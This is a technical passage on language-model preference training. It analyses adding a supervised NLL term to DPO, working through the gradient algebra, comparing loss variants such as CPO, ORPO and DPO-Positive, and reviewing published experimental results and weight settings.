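The measure is harder to apply after preference training because it needs a teacher whose predictions count as correct. The reference model cannot be that teacher, since the developer wants the trained model to move away from it. A low excess also does not guarantee good answers. If the trained model writes repetitive text that both it and the teacher can easily predict, their predictions may agree closely while the text gets worse.

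### Do errors accumulate or do models recover?

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* argues that errors accumulate because every step in ordinary supervised data follows correct steps, so the model never practises recovering from a mistake. When it makes one, it continues reasoning from the faulty text as if it were correct. The paper also cites results from imitation learning in which the bound on the total error grows faster than the length of the text. However, a bound limits the worst case and gives little indication of how often a particular model fails.

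The usual calculation assumes that every error is fatal. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,294-token response would then have about a two-in-a-million chance of being right. That was the median length of the forced responses from Sheikh's once-trained model after the bare-answer stage, yet the model solved 94.8% of the problems. If all its responses had been that long, this accuracy would allow only about one fatal error per 24,000 tokens, so the model either makes very few errors or corrects most of them.

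We can't determine which from accuracy alone, but there is some direct evidence of correction. Sheikh cites earlier work that found the base model Qwen2.5-3B checks its steps and backtracks even before any fine-tuning for reasoning. In Sheikh's own experiments, the software added the word "Wait" whenever a response ended early or without a final answer, and the model carried on. This raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3% to 71.7% after instruction training, but only from 22.5% to 26.1% after the bare-answer stage.

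In the completion experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a poor opening lowered the quality of the completed response, so models did not fully recover. But the difference kept growing as the supplied text got longer, which suggests that the first few tokens had not already decided the outcome. Long chains of reasoning also give a model room to correct a mistake, while a short answer or a refusal may end before it can. How much an early token matters therefore needs to be measured for each model and task.

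### The supplied-opening test

A developer can do this by giving the model the first $k$ tokens of the preferred response and letting it write the rest. The steps are:

1. Choose prompts from outside the training data for which a good response is available.
2. For each prompt, supply the first $k$ tokens of that response, with $k$ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on.
3. Sample several completions at each $k$, with the same decoding settings the model will use later.
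4. Judge whether the full response shows the preferred behaviour, and plot the share of successes against $k$.

Three hypothetical models show how to read the result. All of them rank the same pairs correctly but succeed in only 4% of free generations.

| Tokens supplied | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 86% | 6% | 19% |
| 49 | 88% | 8% | 52% |
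| 50 | 88% | 87% | 53% |

Model A can write the preferred response but does not start it, as in the example where the first token has probability 0.02. Model B goes wrong at token 50, so a better opening would not help it. Model C improves gradually, which suggests that it needs guidance throughout or that the supplied text contains more and more of the answer.

The probability of the opening helps to explain the success rate at $k=0$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes the first token of the preferred response, $S_1$ the success rate after that token, and $S_{\text{other}}$ the success rate after any other. Under plain sampling,

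$$S_0=p\,S_1+(1-p)\,S_{\text{other}}.$$

For Model A, with $p=0.02$, the other openings succeed only about 2% of the time, so the unlikely first token is the obstacle. If $S_0$ had been 84%, the other openings would also have succeeded about 84% of the time, and the low probability of this opening would be harmless.

A supplied opening can give away the answer, so $k$ should be small enough to exclude it. Running the same test on the reference model shows how much the hint itself helps. The supplied text should also end at a token boundary, since splitting a token can lead to a continuation the model would not otherwise write. With 200 prompts and one sample for each, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small steps in the curve may be noise.

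The developer can also test openings from rejected responses. If one rejected token lowers the success rate from 80% to 10%, the model rarely recovers from a bad start. If the same drop takes fifty tokens, the model can correct early mistakes, and making the preferred response's first token more likely may help less than the developer hopes.

A developer can also reverse the test to check the openings the trained model writes. Xiao and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 500 prompts, cut them off at various lengths, and had the SFT model finish each opening three times. Because the same model wrote every ending, differences in the reward scores came from the openings. The models trained with POET produced better openings at every length. If a model writes good continuations but poor openings, the software can supply the opening in actual use, as Sheikh did for the reasoning block,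 provided that one opening suits every prompt. Otherwise, training has to make the opening more likely.

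## Adding a supervised term on the preferred response

The most direct way to make a response more likely is to train on it. A developer can do this in the same run as DPO by adding the SFT loss on the preferred response to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin and $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The second part is the supervised term, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this term helps keep the preferred text likely in absolute terms, not just more likely than the rejected text.

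### The combined gradient

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The gradient of the margin is $\beta(g^+-g^-)$, and the slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The supervised term contributes $\lambda g^+$. A step of gradient descent on the combined loss therefore moves the parameters along

$$(w+\lambda)\,g^+-w\,g^-,\qquad w=\beta\,\sigma(-m).$$

In plain DPO, $\lambda$ is zero, so the upward and downward pushes have the same weight $w$. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise splits the DPO gradient into a positive and a negative part that share one weight. The supervised term strengthens only the upward push. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that changing beta cannot do this for a given pair, because beta changes the size of the DPO gradient but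 not its direction.

For a small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$(w+\lambda)\|g^+\|^2-w\,g^+\!\cdot g^-.$$

In the earlier pair, with $g^+=(1,0)$ and $g^-=(2,1)$, the preferred response became less likely under plain DPO. With the supervised term, its change is $(w+\lambda)-2w=\lambda-w$, so it becomes more likely if $\lambda$ is larger than $w$. When beta is 0.1 and the margin is zero, $w$ is 0.05.

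On such a pair, the supervised term also pushes up the rejected response, which changes by $2(w+\lambda)-5w=2\lambda-3w$ in total, so the gap between the two responses changes by $2w-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ lies between $w$ and $2w$, the preferred response gains probability and the gap still widens. Above $2w$, both responses become more likely and the gap shrinks. In general, the supervised term by itself narrows the gap whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. Plain DPO lowers the preferred response under the same condition, so the term weakens the ranking on the pairs that most need it.

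### What the supervised term changes

In the Canberra example, the two trained models gave the right answer 1% and 90% of the time, but both had a DPO loss of 0.49. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the first model's combined loss is 0.49 + 0.46 = 0.95 and the second's is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The combined loss depends on the probability of the right answer itself, as well as on how that probability compares with the wrong answer's.

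The scores of the three answers show where the extra probability comes from. If training could adjust each score independently, a DPO step would raise the score of "Canberra" by $w$, lower that of "Melbourne" by $w$ and leave that of "Sydney" unchanged. The supervised term would raise the score of "Canberra" by $\lambda(1-0.10)$ and lower that of "Sydney" by $0.80\lambda$, because "Sydney" has a probability of 0.80. Only the supervised term directly changes the scores of answers outside the pair, and it lowers the scores of the most probable ones the most.

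The supervised term also covers any opening that both responses share, which cancels out of the DPO loss. If the first token has a probability of 0.02, the term pushes its score up with a weight of $0.98\lambda$. A later token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of only $0.01\lambda$. The term therefore acts mostly on the tokens that keep the model from writing the preferred response, while DPO can widen its margin through many small gains elsewhere.

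Finally, the supervised term keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred response after the preference gradient has faded. With beta at 0.1, $w$ drops from 0.05 at a margin of zero to 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 is therefore a fifth of $w$ at a margin of zero and about 15 times $w$ at a margin of 5.

When the reference model favours the rejected response, DPO's push can fade too early. It weakens as soon as the trained model does better than the reference model, even if the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction". In the earlier example with a lead of 20 nats, a loss of 0.3 left the trained model wrong by 9.5 nats, and $w$ had already fallen to about half its starting value. The supervised term would still push at full strength there,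 but it would push just as hard if the ranking were correct, because it doesn't depend on the rejected response. If its weight is large enough, it can raise the preferred response's likelihood too far.

### Five versions of the loss

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide the supervised term by the length of the preferred response:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}.$$

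The margin stays a difference of total log-probabilities. For a response of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 1 is therefore the same as a $\lambda$ of 0.005. Weights from different papers are comparable only if both papers divide by length or neither does.

The regularized preference optimization of Liu and colleagues does not have to supervise the preferred response. It supervises responses from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which means any chosen source of responses:

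$$-\log\sigma(m)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $\eta$ is a weight, not a step size. The baseline could be the initial model, but the term would then keep the trained model near its starting point without favouring the better response. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments, which gives the ordinary supervised term.

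DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\beta\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

With $\lambda$ at 5, a fall of 1 nat in the preferred response adds a penalty equal to 5 nats of margin, so the rejected response has to fall by 6 nats to bring the loss back to its starting value. Because the penalty is inside the logistic function, it multiplies the upward push on the preferred response by $1+\lambda$, and its effect fades together with the preference gradient. The penalty is zero once the preferred response is back at its reference probability, so in the Canberra example it would be zero with the right answer at 10%. It also depends on the response's total log-probability, so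 gains on later tokens can offset a loss on the first one.

The last two losses drop the reference model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), from Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

Its preference part depends on the trained model's own ranking, so the weight $w$ does not become small before the model corrects that ranking. If the rejected response leads by 20 nats, $w$ starts at 0.088 and falls to 0.05 only when the two responses are equally likely. Xu and colleagues derive the supervised part from a limit on how far the model can move from the distribution of preferred responses. Their proof assumes that this distribution gives each preferred translation a probability of 1, as if every sentence had only one good translation.

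Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from SFT and add a preference term to it, so their $\lambda$ weights the preference part:

$$-\log P(y^+)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y^+)}{1-P(y^+)}-\log\frac{P(y^-)}{1-P(y^-)}\right).$$

$P(y)$ is the length-normalised probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, as *RainbowPO* (2024) states in its comparison of ORPO with CPO. A larger $\lambda$ in ORPO makes the supervised part relatively weaker, the reverse of its effect in the other losses.

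The last column of the table compares all of these on one scale, using the ratio of the weight on $g^+$ to the weight on $g^-$ in each gradient at the start of training. The ratios are calculated for two equally likely 200-token responses, with beta at 0.1 and, for ORPO, a $P$ of 0.5.

| Loss | Response the added term supervises | Reference model | Upward push divided by downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
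| DPO | none | yes | 1 |
| DPO-Positive | preferred, if it falls below its reference probability | yes | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, $\eta=0.005$ | baseline policy's; the preferred one in their experiments | yes | 1.01 |
| Pang and colleagues, $\alpha=1$ | preferred | yes | 1.1 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | preferred | no | 11 |
| CPO | preferred | no | 21 |

The weights in the table come from the papers' experiments. ORPO and CPO are close to supervised fine-tuning with a small penalty on the rejected response, while the losses of Pang and Liu start out as DPO with slightly more weight on the preferred response. That relative weight grows during training. For the loss of Pang and colleagues, the ratio rises from 1.1 to about 2 by the time the margin reaches 3.

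### Experiments with and without the term

In 2024, Pang and colleagues compared DPO with and without the supervised term on Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model sampled 30 solutions for each training problem in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The researchers then paired solutions that had the right final answer with ones that had a wrong answer, making ten pairs per problem and between 55,000 and 60,000 in total. They did similar runs on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding after one round of training, so these figures measure free generation.

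| Test | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO | SFT, then DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, adding the supervised term to DPO raised the score by 11.3 points. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, even though it trains on the same preferred solutions. SFT raises the probability of those solutions, but DPO can then lower it, whereas the supervised term acts at every step of DPO training. With the term in the loss, the score was 73.1% with or without a preliminary SFT stage.

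The results on the other two tests are less clear. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a gain of two points over DPO could be due to chance. On MATH, the model trained with the term scored 5.3 points higher than DPO but only 0.9 higher than plain SFT, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the supervised part.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the solutions. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, especially after SFT, while adding the supervised term made them more likely. The margin between preferred and rejected solutions grew in every GSM8K run. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, plain DPO made the preferred solutions very slightly more likely. Likelihood displacement therefore cannot explain why plain DPO did not improve results on MATH, though the likelihood of the preferred solutions may have risen too little to help.

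SFT alone had the opposite problem, raising the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, although it never trained on the rejected ones. Hong and colleagues found the same effect when they trained OPT-350M, a small model, on only the preferred replies from HH-RLHF. Right and wrong solutions share much of their style and wording, which SFT makes more likely.

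*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the term's benefit differently. In its account, DPO can teach a model to tell good reasoning from bad without teaching it to produce the good reasoning, because the preferred response may be very unlike anything the model would write. That might hold for pairs from other sources, but it doesn't fit these experiments well, since nearly all the preferred solutions were the model's own samples. Pang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that both responses in their pairs already had a reasonably high probability, and leave open whether the term is necessary when the text comes from other models.

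Xu and colleagues used pairs of that kind to train models to translate between English and five other languages, starting from ALMA-13B-LoRA. Each source sentence had three translations, one each from a human translator, GPT-4 and the ALMA model. They scored all three with two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and paired the best with the worst. The table gives the average XCOMET score of each trained model's translations.

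| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| DPO with supervised term | 89.05 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 89.11 | 94.05 |

DPO alone made translations slightly worse both into and out of English, while DPO with the supervised term improved them. Adding the term raised XCOMET scores by 2.47 points into English and 1.28 points out of English. Under the conversion Xu and colleagues use, a difference of 1.24 points matches human judgement about 80% of the time, so the gain out of English is only just above that threshold.

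XCOMET had also helped to choose the training pairs, which could inflate the scores. To check this for CPO, Xu and colleagues had four bilingual speakers rate the original model's and the CPO model's translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The original model averaged 4.86 and the CPO model 5.16. They did not have people compare DPO with and without the term. The training pairs were also unusual in that even the rejected translations were often good. When they replaced the rejected translations with artificially damaged copies of the preferred ones, CPO did worse.

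The ORPO experiments are weaker evidence about the supervised term alone, because ORPO also removes the reference model, changes the preference part and merges two training stages. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. With the smaller OPT models on HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's responses above DPO's in 41.7% of cases at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. The baselines may not have been strong. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with SFT and DPO, its outputs were too poor to evaluate.

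ORPO also made the models' responses to the same prompt less varied. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were. For Phi-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO, and for Llama 2 it was 0.90 and 0.89. A supervised term would likely reduce variety because it concentrates probability on the preferred responses. Less varied responses may suit a maths problem better than a request for ideas.

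Hong and colleagues argue that combining SFT with a ratio of plain probabilities, as CPO does, lowers the rejected response's probability too much, and that ORPO's odds ratio lowers it less aggressively. CPO's results suggest that this problem is avoidable. With beta at 0.1, CPO's downward push on that probability starts at a twentieth of the weight of its supervised term.

### The term as an adversarial regularizer

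Liu and colleagues started with a problem in learning from preferences and derived the supervised term algebraically, rather than starting by adding SFT to DPO.

The problem is that a finite set of pairs leaves many rewards undetermined. The one pair in the Canberra example shows that "Canberra" is better than "Melbourne" but gives no information about "Sydney". A reward function that gives "Sydney" a very high reward fits the data as well as one that gives it a very low reward. If training happens to settle on the first function, the model will answer "Sydney".

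Their remedy is to choose the model that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Big\}.$$

The response $y$ comes from the model $\pi$ and $y'$ from the baseline policy. The last term is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function $r$ on the preference pairs. An imaginary opponent picks $r$ to make the model do badly, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ penalizes the opponent for contradicting the pairs. No pair involves "Sydney", so the opponent can give it a low reward without penalty, and a model that answers "Sydney" does badly. The formula includes the baseline's reward because preference pairs only give information about differences between rewards.

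Three steps turn this into a loss that a developer can use. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the maximum and minimum can trade places without changing the solution. For a fixed $r$, the best model is then the one from the derivation of DPO, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and the best value of the part that depends on $\pi$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains of the expectation is $-r(x,y')+\beta\log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of the model, as DPO does, gives

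$$-r(x,y')+\beta\log Z(x)=-\beta\log\pi(y'\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The $Z$ terms cancel, and the last term does not depend on the model being trained. This leaves $-\eta\beta\log\pi(y'\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss on the baseline's response, and the data loss becomes the DPO loss. In this setting, solving for the opponent produces the supervised term, which is why Liu and colleagues call the term an adversarial regularizer.

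The theory also comes with a guarantee, which depends on how well the pairs cover the responses of whatever model one wants to match. Liu and colleagues measure this with a coefficient $C$. It compares how wrong a reward function can be on the responses of the target model and the baseline with how wrong it is on the pairs in the dataset. $C$ is at most the largest value of

$$\frac{d(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}{\mu(x,y,y')},$$

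where $d$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is now the target model and $\mu$ is the distribution of the training pairs. The ratio stays moderate if the dataset contains the kind of response the target model gives. It becomes infinite if the target model gives responses that never occur in the dataset. The dataset does not have to cover bad responses, so Liu and colleagues call this partial coverage.

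If $C$ is finite and there are $N$ pairs, then with high probability the trained model's expected reward falls short of the target model's by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

Rewards range from 0 to $R$, and $\iota$ grows with the variety of reward functions considered. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

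The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ can make the bound too loose to use. With $R=5$, people would prefer the best response to the worst in 99.3% of comparisons. Even with $C$ and $\iota$ set to 1 and the KL term ignored, 60,000 pairs give a bound of about 112, though no two models can differ by more than 5. Reducing the bound to 5 would take about 30 million pairs. With $R=1$, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.07, but people would then prefer the best response to the worst in only 73% of comparisons.

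The guarantee applies to free generation, unlike a guarantee about ranking, because the expected reward is an average over sampled responses. But it is also an average over prompts, so the model can still fail completely on some of them. The bound does not cover greedy decoding or a lowered temperature, and it does not imply that any particular preferred response becomes likely. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, the bound only guarantees that the trained model will match a mediocre one. The argument also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can check for a large network.

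In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues added the term to the published DPO recipes for two models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma. In both cases the preferred responses ended up with a clearly higher log-probability than under DPO. The effect on what the models wrote was smaller:

| Measure | Zephyr-beta, DPO → with term | Zephyr-gemma, DPO → with term |
|---|---|---|
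| MT-Bench score, from 1 to 10 | 7.28 → 7.38 | 7.69 → 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% → 23.3% | 15.4% → 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 17.3% → 21.0% | 13.7% → 13.9% |

On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the term 56% of the time for Zephyr-beta and 54% for Zephyr-gemma. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is strong evidence. The term's weight was also very small. If the code followed the formula with $\eta$ at 0.005, the supervised term's gradient on the preferred response started at 1% of the preference term's and exceeded it only when the margin was above 5.3.

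A second set of runs on Zephyr-gemma used the length-normalised form with a weight of 0.2. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9% with the term. Accuracy stayed at 54.2% on a set of Python programming problems and fell from 50.0% to 49.8% on ARC-Challenge. With Pang's results, this suggests that the term helps most on problems that need a long chain of correct steps, where each step must be likely enough for the model to generate it. In Razin's refusal experiment, the term stopped the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering the data did.

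### Use in published recipes

Developers of large models quickly adopted the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a DPO stage that includes an NLL term on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2. Llama 3's developers added it to keep the log-probability of those responses from falling and to preserve the desired format for generated text.

For a related reason, they also left the formatting tokens, including the marker that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. With these tokens in the loss, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. They hypothesize that because both responses contain these tokens, the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. The two pushes cancel exactly in an opening that both responses share, but not at the end marker, which follows different text in each response. Training can therefore make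 the model less likely to stop after text like the rejected response.

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also describes a weighted SFT loss on the preferred responses. This loss trains the model to imitate the preferred response even when it is poor, so the developers used a reward model to select pairs whose preferred response was good, not just better than the rejected one. In a later stage they switched to a loss that aims for a margin matching the difference in quality between the two responses, and kept the supervised term with a weight of only 0.00001. *AIPO* (2024) added the term to repeated rounds of preference training after the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses had fallen.

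The abbreviation RPO can confuse readers who compare these recipes, because it stands for reasoning preference optimization in Pang et al., regularized preference optimization in Liu et al., and reward-aware preference optimization in the Nemotron-4 report.

The combination was still in use in 2025 and 2026. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) is a model that evaluates other models' answers by writing a critique and then a verdict. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and an NLL term, tried weights of 0.5 and 1, and settled on 1. By 2026 developers no longer had to write the loss by hand. In TRL, a widely used training library, they could list two losses, "sigmoid" for DPO and "sft", each with a weight of 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows. Whether the software divides the second loss by length is worth checking, because doing so makes that loss 200 times weaker for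 a 200-token response.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, do not divide the supervised term by length, to keep it on the same scale as the DPO term. They work with models that read images and text, and build pairs from the model's own responses. A judge model scores each response against a checklist written for that question. The preferred response must meet nearly all the essential points, and they discard any that repeats itself or mixes languages.

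Their results show that the effect of the supervised term depends heavily on which response it supervises. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 81.14 on three tests of visual question answering. Training on pairs that passed the checklist raised the average to 82.69. Training on pairs selected only by the final answer lowered it to 75.82, although the same selection method had worked for Pang and colleagues two years earlier. A response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or by luck on a multiple-choice question, and a supervised term makes the faulty reasoning more likely along with the answer.

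## Setting the weight of the supervised term and recognising when it fails

A supervised term with weight $\lambda = 1$ can be a slight correction to DPO or can leave DPO with hardly any influence, depending on $\beta$, the length of the responses, and whether the software sums or averages the token log-probabilities. A developer who copies $\lambda$ from a paper without checking these settings can be wrong by a factor of 200.

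### Comparing the two weights

At a reward margin of $m$, DPO pushes up the preferred response's total log-probability with weight $w=\beta\sigma(-m)$. The supervised term pushes up the same quantity with weight $\mu$, which is $\lambda$ if the term uses the total log-probability and $\lambda/n$ if it averages over the response's $n$ tokens.

Suppose beta is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1 and the supervised term averages over 200 tokens. At the start of training the margin is zero, so $w$ is 0.05 and $\mu$ is 0.005, and DPO's push is ten times as strong as the supervised push. At a margin of 5, $w$ has dropped to about 0.0007 while $\mu$ stays at 0.005, so the supervised push is about seven times as strong as DPO's. As the model learns a pair, training on that pair therefore shifts from mostly DPO to mostly supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

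The two weights are equal at a margin of

$$m^*=\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\mu}-1\right),$$

which is 2.9 in this example. By then the DPO loss on the pair is down to 0.05. If $\mu$ is more than half of beta, the supervised push is the stronger one from the first step.

| Beta | $\lambda$ | Supervised loss | DPO weight at the start | Supervised weight | Margin where the supervised push takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
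| 0.1 | 1 | average over 200 tokens | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | average over 200 tokens | 0.25 | 0.005 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | average over 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | average over 20 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | total | 0.05 | 1 | stronger from the start |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the supervised term ten times stronger relative to DPO, even if $\lambda$ stays fixed. Liu and colleagues' loss avoids this by using $\eta\beta$ as the supervised weight, so $\beta$ cancels and the takeover margin depends only on $\eta$.

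Averaging also gives more weight to the total log-probability of shorter responses. In a dataset that mixes 20-token refusals with 200-token explanations, the averaged term weights a refusal's total log-probability ten times as heavily as an explanation's.

The sizes of the two losses are a poor guide to the balance between their effects. In the first row of the table, a preferred response with an average loss of 1.4 nats per token would add 1.4 to the combined loss at the start, twice as much as DPO's 0.69. But the supervised term's push on the response would be only a tenth of DPO's.

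### Opposite results on the same benchmark

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The search stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the supervised loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training.

A weight of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 26.1% compared with 24.3% for plain DPO. The raw win rate was 21.9% for both. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. The researchers chose the weight on the same benchmark they used for the comparison, so part of the small gain in length-controlled win rate may come from picking the luckiest of five runs.

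The paper's formula shows a total log-probability, but the software must have averaged over tokens. If half the supervised loss equals 0.69, the loss is about 1.4 nats, which is plausible for one token but not for a response of several hundred. The plain DPO run with the same ranking accuracy used a beta of 0.01. With that beta and 200 tokens, a $\lambda$ of 0.03 gives the supervised term a weight of 0.00015, or 3% of DPO's at the start of training. If a developer followed the printed formula and applied 0.03 to the total, the supervised term would start six times as strong as DPO's.

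Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, but in their comparison the supervised term cut the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 4.3%. They do not state $\lambda$ or say whether they averaged. They also implemented the version with the supervised term themselves, but used a released DPO model that other researchers had tuned.

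The win rates in these two papers are not comparable, so only the differences within each paper are informative. The first used an older GPT-4 model as the judge and the second used GPT-4.1, which may be why plain DPO scored 24.3% in one and 9.4% in the other.

In a third comparison, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*) trained three models on UltraFeedback. DPO with the supervised term did worse than plain DPO on all three. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

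| Source and model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Mismatch*, Llama-3-8B | – | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| Pang and colleagues (2026), Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Im and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Im and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| Im and colleagues, OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

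Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to have collapsed because the supervised term was too strong. Its length-normalised reward accuracy on UltraFeedback was 37.7%, compared with 74.7% under DPO. A value below 50% means that, on most pairs, training made the rejected response more likely relative to the preferred one, which the DPO term would have counteracted if it had dominated.

Im and colleagues chose their settings by win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval. The model's win rate was 90.0% before training, 91.7% after DPO and 76.4% after DPO with the supervised term. As the weight of that term approaches zero, the combined loss becomes the DPO loss, so a small enough weight should have given a win rate close to 91.7%. Their search probably did not include weights that small for this model.

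All five rows are consistent with a very weak supervised term helping slightly on UltraFeedback and a stronger one doing harm. Showing this directly would take a single study that reports generation results at every weight, and nobody has done one.

### Preferred responses that are not worth imitating

A preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one. Suppose a judge rates a model's usual answers 6 out of 10, and a preference pair contains answers rated 4 and 2. With DPO, the model can still learn something useful from the difference. But the supervised term trains it to write the answer rated 4, and if it does so in 30% of samples, the average rating falls from 6 to 5.4.

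UltraFeedback seems to have this problem for some models. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran SFT on Llama-3-8B using only the dataset's preferred responses, the model's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 0.3%. They suggest that the dataset was designed for comparing responses rather than imitating them.

Results for DPO-Positive, which also guards against a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, are similar. It scored below plain DPO on all four models on which these two papers tested it, so a fall in that likelihood was apparently not what limited these models' scores.

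A small amount of imitation helped in another experiment by Pang and colleagues. They sorted the pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, trained with DPO on the pairs with clear differences, and then ran SFT on the preferred responses of the 7,387 closest pairs. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 14.4%, from 9.4% for ordinary DPO. It was 6.5% when they moved about 18,700 pairs to the SFT stage, and 3.8% with about 30,700 pairs. The gain may be specific to AlpacaEval, because even the best version scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 20.4% for DPO.

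Yu and colleagues compared pairs chosen by a checklist with pairs chosen by the final answer. They set the supervised weight to zero in those runs, so the drop in accuracy came from plain DPO on badly chosen pairs and is not evidence about the supervised term. They tested the term in a separate comparison across types of task, where adding it worsened results on most types. It helped with counting, because the original model tended to state a total before it had counted, while the preferred responses gave the count first and then the total.

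### Damage on prompts outside the pairs

The supervised term protects the preferred responses in the dataset but does not directly protect the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) used free generation to measure the damage to other tasks, with Qwen3.5-4B and questions about company filings.

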